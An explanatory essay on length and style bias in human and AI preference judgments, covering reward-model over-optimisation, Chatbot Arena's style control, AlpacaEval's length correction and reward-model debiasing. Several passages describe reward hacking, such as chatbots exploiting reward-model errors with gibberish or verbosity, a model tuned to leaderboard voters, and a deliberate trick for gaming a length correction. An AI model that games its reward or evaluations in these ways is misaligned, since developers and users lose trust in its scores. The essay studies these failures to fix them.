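# Length and Style Bias in AI Training: A Fixable Error or a Limit on Learning from Human Judgment

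## Length and style bias in ratings, and the two views of what it means

Length and style bias is the tendency, when comparing two texts, to prefer the one that is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, apart from any difference in content. Both people and AI systems that act as judges show it. The bias matters because developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on such comparisons. If long answers with bold headings win, the training will produce a model that writes them.

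Almost everyone in the field agrees that the bias exists, but they disagree about what it means. On the fixable view, it is an engineering fault that statistical controls and better-designed rewards can remove. On the ceiling view, it is a symptom of a limit: when a model's work is scored only by judgment, the model cannot get much better than its judges can recognise. The first view favours investing in cleaner rewards, and the second favours investing in other sources of feedback. They also lead to different predictions about what happens when someone removes the bias.

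### From preference labels to a score

Developers build a chatbot by training a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then tuning it on examples of good answers, and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. For some tasks, called verifiable tasks, a program can work out the score by running the model's code against tests or comparing its result with a known answer. No program can do this for unverifiable tasks, such as writing a condolence letter or a short story, so their score has to come from somebody's judgment.

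Judgment is useful here because, as the RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* points out, people can easily assess many things that nobody can write down as an exact formula, such as a backflip. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. An AI system can replace the rater without changing the rest of the procedure.

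Developers then need to turn a pile of choices into a number for any answer, including answers that no rater has seen. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

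If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. A reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with a modified last layer, that takes in a request and an answer and outputs the score r. Developers adjust it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

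This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from bad ones. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The scores that best fit those labels will be 0.41 points higher for the longer answer (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the reward model will give long answers in general roughly the same advantage. Length, headings, bold type and a confident tone are surface features, meaning properties that anyone can see without judging the content.

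The last step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is to train the chatbot on the reward model's score. Developers maximise the average score minus a penalty, β × KL. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the answers the chatbot now gives, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The developer chooses β to set how heavily movement is penalised. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a mathematical study of how this kind of training can fail, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the chatbot's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model is most reliable. Many developers now run the training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO),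 an algorithm that samples several answers to one request, scores them all, and makes those above the group's average more probable and those below it less.

If training goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the quality of the answers, judged by a measure not used in training, starts to fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

### Noise averages out and bias stays

Ratings can be wrong because raters are erratic, or because they all lean the same way. More raters help only with the erratic part.

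Suppose an answer deserves a 6 out of 10, but raters give it 6.5 on average because it is long. Individual ratings scatter around 6.5 with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of two points). The expected squared error of a rating is the variance plus the square of the bias. For one rater, that is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. For the mean of a hundred independent raters, the variance falls to 4/100, so the error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. A million raters would bring it almost to 0.25, and more ratings could not bring it below that. The variance and the squared bias are equal at sixteen raters. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the bias, and adding raters only makes the estimate of the biased average, 6.5, more precise.

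A reward model in effect averages over many labels, so a bigger dataset makes it less noisy but also makes it reproduce the raters' shared leanings more faithfully. Leanings that raters don't share, such as when some love bullet points and others hate them, largely cancel out and look like noise.

### A bias need not be a ceiling

A small calculation shows that a model trained on a biased score won't necessarily stop improving.

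The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n selection, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality and length of the answers follow independent standard normal distributions (bell curves with average 0 and standard deviation 1). Suppose also that a very bad judge gives length as much weight as quality, so that the score is the sum of the two.

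A judge with no bias who picks the best of 16 answers gains 1.77 standard deviations of quality over an average answer. The biased judge, who scores the sum of quality and length, gains 1.25. That sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50, and on average half of that is quality and half is length. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the unbiased judge gains 3.24 and the biased one 2.29. The bias reduces the gain in quality by 29% for any n. The biased judge can make up the loss by choosing from more answers, since picking the best of 100 yields 1.77, the same as an unbiased pick from 16. If length has three times the weight of quality, the loss rises to 68%, but quality still climbs as n grows. The excess length, however, gets worse as n grows. With equal weights, the biased judge's pick from 1,000 answers averages 2.29 standard deviations above the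 mean in length, the same as in quality.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version. If the error in the score is independent of quality and light-tailed (extreme values become rare very quickly, as they do under a bell curve), and quality has no upper bound, then quality rises without limit as optimisation gets stronger. This holds for a selector who keeps only answers that score above an ever higher threshold. It also holds for a developer who trains with an ever smaller KL penalty, provided quality is light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues add that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

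### What does produce a cap

A cap can arise when too much of the surface feature does harm. A second paragraph of explanation may help a reader, but a tenth probably wastes their time. The judge in the example scores an answer by adding its length to its content. Suppose the answer's real worth is instead its content minus a quarter of the square of its length, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Answers that score 0 then have an average worth of −0.125. Average worth peaks at 0.875 at a score of 4 and falls back to −0.125 at a score of 8, even though the judge rates those answers higher. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers barely gets past the peak. Reinforcement learning can go much further because it changes the model itself.

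Some indirect evidence suggests that real reward models behave like this. Kwa and colleagues measured two openly available ones and found light tails, which by their own theorem ought to rule out over-optimisation if errors are independent of quality. Yet earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had shown over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors are not independent of quality, and that pushing the score's error upwards brings out features that readers dislike. They concede that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

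Heavy tails can also produce a cap. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare, as with financial returns. If the surface feature has much heavier tails than quality, an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme surface feature rather than extreme quality. In the limit, the top-scoring answers are no better on average than an answer picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a related, harsher result, in which normally distributed error does very little damage, but error with a power-law tail heavier than the goal's makes score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

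The KL penalty does not protect against this when scores have a heavy tail. Suppose a model gives an answer that scores 50,000 points once in every 10,000 tries. Its average score rises by five points, yet it has hardly moved from its starting point, because under a heavy tail the original model also produced such answers occasionally. To see whether real reward models behave this way, Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a small chat model and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for abnormal inputs with high scores. A chatbot that used the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would incur an enormous KL penalty for a gain of two or three hundredths of a point. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main worry with length and formatting, and they are also the easiest condition to remove, since a developer can bound the score.

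The outcome depends on how errors relate to quality as well as on tail thickness. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and analyzes a case in which large errors fall mainly on poor answers. In that case, high scores go with low quality, and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

The dispute depends most on what happens when raters cannot tell answers apart above some level of quality. In the bell-curve example, if the judge sees quality accurately only up to one standard deviation above average, all answers beyond that line look equally good and only length affects their scores. As the number of candidates grows, the average quality of the winner rises towards 1.53, which is the average quality of all answers above the line. If the length bias is removed completely, the judge picks at random among those answers,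 so the limit is still 1.53. Removing the bias is useful because the judge needs fewer candidates to reach that limit and the chosen answers are shorter, but the judge still cannot identify the best ones. An unbiased judge who could see quality accurately at every level would have got 3.24 from the same 1,000 answers.

Quality can be capped even when the score is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad answers, but erratic, though unbiased, for those within one standard deviation of the middle. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling answers whose scores are too high by chance. (The paper gives the limit of quality in this example as 0, but working it through gives 1, the upper edge of the erratic range. Quality is capped in either case.) *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes the same point about real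 training. The quality of the result depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that.

### The ceiling view

The best-known statement of the ceiling view is Andrej Karpathy's *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024). Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, imagines that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, on human preferences instead of wins. Labellers would look at two board positions and choose the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would imitate their impressions, which he calls a "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play towards positions that made a good impression. He expects that this would have led nowhere interesting, because a position can make a good impression without leading to a win, and because training would soon find positions unlike anything in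 the reward model's data that scored very highly by accident.

Karpathy sees both faults in language models. In an extreme case of the accidental kind, a chatbot answers "The the the the the the" and gets an excellent score. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data as bad examples, but then other bad answers that score well appear. He therefore concludes that developers can run RLHF for a few hundred or a few thousand steps and then have to stop.

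Of these two faults, only the gap between impressing people and being right supports the ceiling view, that learning from human judgment is itself limited. That gap lies in the raters, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would reproduce it. The gibberish arises because the reward model copies the raters poorly. Any human rater would reject a string of "the", so a better copy might fix the problem.

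Karpathy also thinks that RLHF helps, and his favourite reason is that choosing is easier than writing. A labeller who could not write a good poem about paperclips can still pick the best of several, so a model can learn to write better than its raters. Any limit would therefore depend on how well people judge writing, and they may judge it much better than they produce it.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, put the case more strongly. David Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences. If a model finds a better strategy than any the rater knows, and the rater underrates it, training removes it. The result, they write, is usually "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They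 propose grounded rewards, which measure what happened in the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system, resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or tensile strength for a system that designs materials.

Their own examples suggest that some unverifiable tasks can still have grounded feedback. They count a person's report that a cake they ate was tasty as grounded, in contrast with an expert's assessment of the recipe. By that standard, a reader's enjoyment of a story is a consequence of the story, and arguably as grounded as a reward can be. The ceiling on learning from human judgment would then come much more from paid raters who skim two drafts and click on one than from readers in general.

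In a later essay, *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) turned from the faults of RLHF to what makes a task trainable. He writes that a model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times, and get an automatic reward for each attempt. He expects rapid progress on tasks that meet all three requirements, possibly beyond the best experts. On other tasks, models have to improve through imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from other training, and he names creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag.

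He has since moved somewhat towards the other view. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, the edited record of a talk in April, Karpathy (2026) concedes that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing, a panel of AI judges might give something reasonable. He saw no fundamental obstacle to models acquiring taste and thought that the laboratories had not got round to it yet.

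Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is sometimes cited in support of the ceiling view as well. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by Tanay Jaipuria of the venture capital firm Wing, opens with Amodei's remark about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. Amodei made the remark early in 2026 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where he called such tasks his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty". But he then said he was almost certain there was a reliable path to them, because training on verifiable tasks was already improving performance on unverifiable ones. The failure he could imagine was that this improvement would carry over only partly. His remarks therefore give the ceiling view little support, but they do suggest that a model might get better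 at writing novels without anyone having found a better way to score them.

### The fixable view

People who hold the fixable view have mostly argued for it by building corrections for the bias. The operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, use a method called style control. They estimate by regression how much length and formatting add to a chatbot's chance of winning, then remove that effect. Other researchers redesign reward models so that length no longer affects the score.

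They argue that a surface feature is, by definition, one that people can see without judging the content, so a program can measure it and developers can correct for it. Developers can match pairs of answers for length before asking raters to choose, subtract length's estimated effect from the score, or penalize the model for extra words. They can also point to the best-of-n example, where a judge who gave length as much weight as quality still raised quality indefinitely, though each gain was smaller by a constant factor. On this view, finding a length bias in a reward model is good news because it means some improvement is easy to get.

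None of this addresses the objection that raters can't tell good answers from excellent ones. Proponents of the fixable view reply that people judge badly when they are asked a bad question. A rubric reward replaces "which is better?" with a list of criteria, often written by experts, that an AI judge checks one by one. Jaipuria explains that whether an answer mentions one thing and avoids another is close to checkable, even if its overall merit isn't. *Chasing the Tail* also supports this view. If accuracy among the best answers matters most, developers know where to focus their effort, and the paper proposes focusing it on rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a way to improve a model's writing by training on rubrics aligned with human experts.

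Rubrics introduce biases of their own. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which falls on the fixable side, tries to repair one that arises when a list of criteria is combined into a single score, usually by a weighted sum. Suppose a warning about a dangerous drug interaction is worth three points and each of a dozen background facts is worth one. An answer that omits the warning but adds four more facts scores higher than one that includes it. Models trained on weighted sums followed this pattern. Their answers covered more and more but became less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by physicians' criteria that the researchers had held back from training.

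The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only the arithmetic, grouping the criteria into dimensions that an answer has to satisfy jointly. This raised appropriateness without reducing coverage. In medicine and dialogue, changing the arithmetic was enough to shift the point of collapse; in science the wording mattered too. This strongly supports the view that a reward can fail through bad design even when the judgment behind it is sound. However, the experiments covered single replies, not whole consultations, and the grader was an AI judge calibrated against physicians. The choice of medicine also matters, because physicians know which omissions are dangerous, so the necessary information was already available and the weighted sum failed to use it. It is much less clear that anyone could write such a list of criteria for a good short story.

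The main weakness of the fixable view is that nobody has a complete list of surface features. Developers controlled for length because they had noticed it. If they remove its effect from the reward, training may instead favor headings, flattery, or some habit nobody has identified yet. This is bias substitution, and if it happened every time, developers would never finish correcting the reward.

### Four tests

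The two views overlap, since someone can believe both that length bias is fully fixable and that raters cannot judge quality above a certain level. The disagreement is about how much usable judgment remains in the ratings once the influence of length and style is removed. Four kinds of evidence bear on this, and all of them need a measure of quality that was not used in the training reward, such as known answers, a separate benchmark or expert readers. Without one, a fix that only shifted the bias to another feature would look like a success.

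The removal test involves removing a bias from the reward, training on what remains, and measuring quality independently. On the fixable view, quality should rise without another surface feature growing in the bias's place. On the ceiling view, quality should stay about level or another surface feature should grow. If the bias removed is length, shorter answers alone do little to distinguish the views, since both predict them.

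In the duration test, developers train on the repaired reward for longer and record when independently measured quality starts to fall. If the faults are in the reward model, each repair should delay the decline and raise peak quality. Peak quality is the better evidence, because a larger KL penalty will also delay the decline by slowing the model's change, and reaching the same peak later doesn't show that the model has passed a ceiling.

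The test of remaining signal doesn't require training a model. Judges compare pairs of answers that match in length, formatting and tone but differ in quality by some independent standard, and the developer counts how often they choose the better one. If they do well even when both answers are excellent, their judgments still contain something to learn from, and the ceiling is higher than the quality of the answers in the test. If they do no better than chance, or 50%, removing more bias from the reward will achieve nothing, and the developer needs different judges or another kind of feedback. This test addresses the disagreement more directly than the other three, but its result holds only for the judges tested, and experts may recognize differences in quality that crowd workers miss.

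Finally, if human judgment sets a low ceiling, the strongest models should level off over time on unverifiable tasks while they keep improving at mathematics and code. Steady gains on both would count against a low ceiling, but they would not show that anyone had fixed the judgments, because the gains might come from the carry-over that Amodei describes. A plateau on unverifiable tasks would also be ambiguous, because the models may have stopped improving or the people comparing them may no longer be able to detect the improvement.

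## Chatbot Arena: correcting a leaderboard for length and formatting

Chatbot Arena's operators began correcting their rankings for length and formatting in August 2024, and they published the method and the numbers. This is a simple first case because the models are already trained and the correction changes only how the operators analyse the votes.

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group. Its operators later formed a company around it, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before then count towards the rankings. Each vote is a preference label from someone who wrote the request and presumably wanted the answer. The operators use the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into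 scores, which they publish on a scale borrowed from chess. On this scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that announced the correction, begins with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. It describes two hypothetical models whose different strengths a single score cannot show: one is good at code and facts but terse, and the other makes more mistakes but writes long, flowery, neatly formatted answers.

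### Adding style to the regression

The ordinary Arena score comes from a logistic regression with one coefficient per model, its strength. Style control adds a coefficient for each of four surface features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The odds of a win then depend on a sum:

log-odds(left answer wins) = strength(left) − strength(right) + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

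Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers, so the length term is positive when the left-hand answer is longer. The operators fit all the coefficients together, then rank the models by strength alone. In effect, they estimate how the models would fare if their answers matched on all four features.

The length coefficient depends on how response length varies from one battle to the next, because the strength coefficients already account for a model that is consistently better. When the same two models are compared many times, one of them sometimes writes more than it usually does. If it also wins more often in those battles, the length coefficient is positive. If one company's models are both better and wordier than another's, that alone does not inflate the coefficient.

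Twenty extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one, so the operators divide the difference in length by the total length of both answers. The result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33, which is 17 times as much. They treat the formatting counts the same way, then rescale all four features to make their coefficients comparable.

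Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit on the rescaled features is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of the time when the models are equally strong, an advantage of about 43 points on the Arena scale. The same increase in the number of lists gives a win rate of just under 51%.

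When the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, and the coefficient for bold type roughly triples. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so without a length term the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The length coefficient may be too high for the same reason, since it includes the effect of anything outside the regression that makes an answer both longer and better.

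### Which models moved

Before the correction, five models in the operators' overall table shared sixth place. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table below shows four of them, along with Claude 3 Opus, under different versions of the correction. "Hard prompts" is a separate ranking based on more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall, uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, uncorrected | Hard prompts, both |
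|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

In LMSYS's table, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B stayed in sixth place overall after the full correction and gained one place on hard prompts, although LMSYS wrote that it rose substantially. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini, moved much more. The overall leader, a version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, stayed first throughout.

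Controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone, even though length has the bigger coefficient. A model's correction also depends on how much its length and formatting differ from those of competing models, and formatting coefficients are larger when length is left out. Ranks exaggerate some of these changes, because a few points can move a model several places where many models have similar scores.

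The correction moved small models down and Claude up, which brought the ranking closer to what people had expected. This is only weak evidence that the correction is right, because the same expectation had prompted the operators to look for a bias.

### An earlier correction, for an AI judge

The same approach had already worked on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that developers of open models used heavily in 2023 and 2024. The tested model answers 805 requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

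*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, April 2024) fitted a regression to these judgments with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. It then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The length term levels off for very large differences but ignores the total length of the answers, so a pair of answers with lengths 500 and 520 is treated the same as a pair with lengths 20 and 40.

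To test how easily a developer could game the benchmark, researchers told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still including what was necessary. On the original benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its usual answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It helped Claude 2.1 less, whose win rate ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before the correction and from 18.2% to 30.3% after it. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, because a more detailed answer may include something useful.

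The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so the comparison used votes from people who favored long answers. Agreement with those votes shows that the corrected benchmark predicts which answers people choose, not necessarily which are good. A likely explanation for the closer agreement with voters who also had a length bias is that GPT-4 Turbo's bias was stronger than theirs, or that developers had exploited it more.

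The changes in rank fit the second possibility. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The biggest losses were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the benchmark's bias toward long answers.

### Tone, and a model tuned to voters

In April 2025 the operators expanded the list of features they corrected for, because newer chatbots had become noticeably more emotional. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone, from very negative to very positive. A Google model labeled the tone. One example of a very positive answer came in response to a question about which actor owned a particular Doberman. The answer calls the question delightful, gives a name, and continues for more than 200 words with six emojis, anecdotes about the dog and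 a list of books.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but tone had a much smaller effect once the regression accounted for the models and the other features. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, compared with 0.238 for length and close to zero for emojis. The length coefficient had hardly changed since August 2024, which suggests that voters' preference for longer answers is fairly stable.

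Users sometimes also ask for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and the current version of Arena's *sentiment control* post suggests that this reflects requests such as "Roast me". Refusing to be rude would make the answer to that request worse, so removing the effect of tone would remove part of the answer's quality.

The combined correction lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Claude 3.7. The Llama model was already controversial because Meta had entered it on the leaderboard but released a different version for download. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's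 battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

The episode showed that a developer can tune a model to Arena's voters, and that sincere, correctly counted votes may then rank a model the public cannot download. A regression can estimate how much of such a model's advantage comes from length, formatting or tone, but it cannot remove an advantage that comes from features it leaves out. The episode also does not show whether tuning the model for voters made its answers worse in other respects, because that would require a measure of quality other than the votes.

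The company responded mainly with rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the April 2026 policy, under which a developer who wants a score through an early public release on the site must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the models turn out to differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see their scores, and Arena shares conversation data with them to help them improve their models.

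Choosing the best-scoring variant is a form of best-of-n selection. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, each with 1,000 votes. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, so the top variant will appear about 17 points better than it is, by luck. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes will correct the inflation from luck, but if voters preferred a variant for its cheerful manner, they will probably keep preferring it.

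### Style control since 2025

In early 2025, the corrected ranking was still secondary. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows the style-controlled rank in a column beside the main one. Grok-3 is first in the main ranking and third after the correction. By July, LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, was using style-controlled scores in its own analysis, *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

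Style control had apparently become the default by August 2025. That month, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style had different effects there and the operators wanted to study them. This exception makes sense only if the other main chat leaderboards used style control. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and has released the code that computes them, as LMArena's *arena rank* explains. Scale AI, which sells training data, also uses style control in its own leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

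In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some conversations with a single model into battles partway through. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression.

Arena stopped relying on votes alone to rank agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or have to try again. These signals are closer to the consequences that Silver and Sutton want to measure, but they also need correcting. Until late September, the score for responding to guidance counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out, so a model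 that made no mistakes earned no credit.

### What the corrected score can claim

LMSYS warned from the start that its analysis was observational. It did not randomly assign longer and shorter versions of the same answer, so length may reflect something else that voters are right to value. LMSYS gave the example of worked reasoning, which makes the answer to a hard question both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials. LMArena repeated the warning when it added tone to the analysis.

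This could distort a ranking. Suppose voters don't care about length but prefer answers that show their reasoning, which win 62% of the time against equally correct answers that don't. Suppose also that showing the reasoning doubles an answer's length. If some models show it only occasionally, their longer answers will win more often, and the regression will attribute those wins to length. A model that always shows its reasoning will then lose about 85 points, its entire advantage, even though voters chose it for a good reason. If models instead ramble on questions they get wrong, length will be associated with mistakes, and the regression will underestimate how much voters like length for its own sake.

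Experiments with an AI judge support the concern that longer answers also contain more content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, varied GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare them with the originals. Answers pasted three times won less than half the time, despite their length. Answers containing unrelated detail, which were about as long as the originals, also did badly. When the researchers asked for comprehensive answers, these won more often than the originals, and concise answers won less often. GPT-4 was therefore responding largely to the additional information in longer answers. That does not prove the information was useful, because the researchers measured its amount by how unpredictable the text was, which rises with word count. Human voters might also react differently.

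Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids an assumption in Arena's regression, which gives length the same coefficient whether someone wants a phone number or an essay. Arena's decision to treat search separately suggests that one coefficient does not suit every use.

Both methods estimate how voters would judge the models if their answers were equally long. Someone choosing a chatbot may reasonably want clear headings and full explanations, and could find the uncorrected ranking more useful. The corrected ranking is better for finding out whether a model wins votes for reasons other than length and formatting. Voters still distinguish between models after the correction, so they must be responding to something else, which may be accuracy, good judgment or charm. We can't tell which from the votes alone, so they don't show whether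 raters can recognise quality at the level where, according to the ceiling view, they should fail.

Arena's operators can estimate the effect of a known surface feature and separate it from the scores of finished models. But a model still in training can change in response to the correction, and Dubois and colleagues found a way to exploit their own length correction without improving any answers. They took answers from GPT-4 and cut most of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that the model would do well if its answers were longer. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. The researchers devised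 this trick by hand, and neither their benchmark nor Arena's votes can show what a model would learn if the corrected score were its training reward.

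## Reward models: removing length bias from the training signal

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained chatbots with a reward based only on answer length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reward reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF achieved with existing reward models. The result made length bias a prominent problem in training as well as evaluation.

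It could mean that the reward models had learned little from their preference labels besides length, that the original answers were too short, or that the judges who measured the improvement also favored longer answers.

A reward model can also learn a formatting preference from very few labels. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took a public preference dataset and deleted every pair in which either answer contained lists, bold type or similar formatting, which left 71,600 pairs. A reward model trained on these scored an answer with a list above one without it 51% of the time, or about chance. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. Adding about 500 of these pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the figure to 77.5%, and adding about 100 raised it to 71.5%. For bold type, the same 0.7% share of biased pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to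 88%.

Zhang and colleagues also used a reward model biased toward bold type and lists to pick the best of 256 answers from Llama-3-8B, a small chatbot from Meta. The share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 43% to 52%, and the share with lists rose from 57% to 64%. So a developer who wants a neutral reward model can't rely on the data being mostly clean.

### Splitting the score, or subtracting a curve

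One repair, *ODIN* (2024) by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs instead of a single score, both calculated from the same internal representation of the answer. During training, the sum of the two outputs has to predict the raters' choices. Extra terms in the training objective push one output to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the chatbot on the other.

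A method that only makes answers longer can look better if the judges like length, so the researchers compared methods' scores at the same answer length. ODIN improved the trade-off between score and length with two different reinforcement learning algorithms. Simpler measures, such as a length penalty, gave their best results only after the researchers tuned several settings together, and they found no clear rule for choosing those settings.

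Huang and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They score a large batch of answers and fit a smooth curve that gives the average score at each length, with answers of similar length counting most. Then they subtract the curve from every score:

corrected score = score − average score of answers of about the same length

Suppose a reward model gives 500-character answers an average score of 0.5 and 2,000-character answers an average of 1.5. The correction subtracts one point more from the longer answers, so the corrected score measures how each answer compares with others of its length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

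The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each character. But reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be far too strong for one and have no effect on another. A fixed penalty also assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues criticise earlier work for that assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, and instead model how the bias varies with length.

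Huang and colleagues tested their curve on 33 reward models with RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The curve raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty, though the worst-affected model lost about one point. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying the same method to formatting raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

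### Overcorrection

Subtracting the curve removes everything in the score that varies with length. This is right only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. They also offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve when the assumption fails.

The correction can make an accurate reward model worse. Suppose a model scores quality perfectly, and longer answers really do tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality. If both are measured in standard deviations, the average score rises by 0.5 for each unit of length, so the correction subtracts 0.5 × length from every score. The corrected score has a variance of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and its correlation with quality is √0.75, or 0.87. If quality and length follow bell curves, it puts one pair of answers in six in the wrong order.

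Now suppose the reward model also has a real bias and adds an undeserved bonus of 0.5 for each unit of length. Its uncorrected score has a correlation of 0.94 with quality. The fitted trend is now 1, half of it deserved, and subtracting all of it still does harm, again leaving a correlation of 0.87. The correction helps only if the undeserved bonus is greater than 1, which means the score gives length more extra weight than it gives quality.

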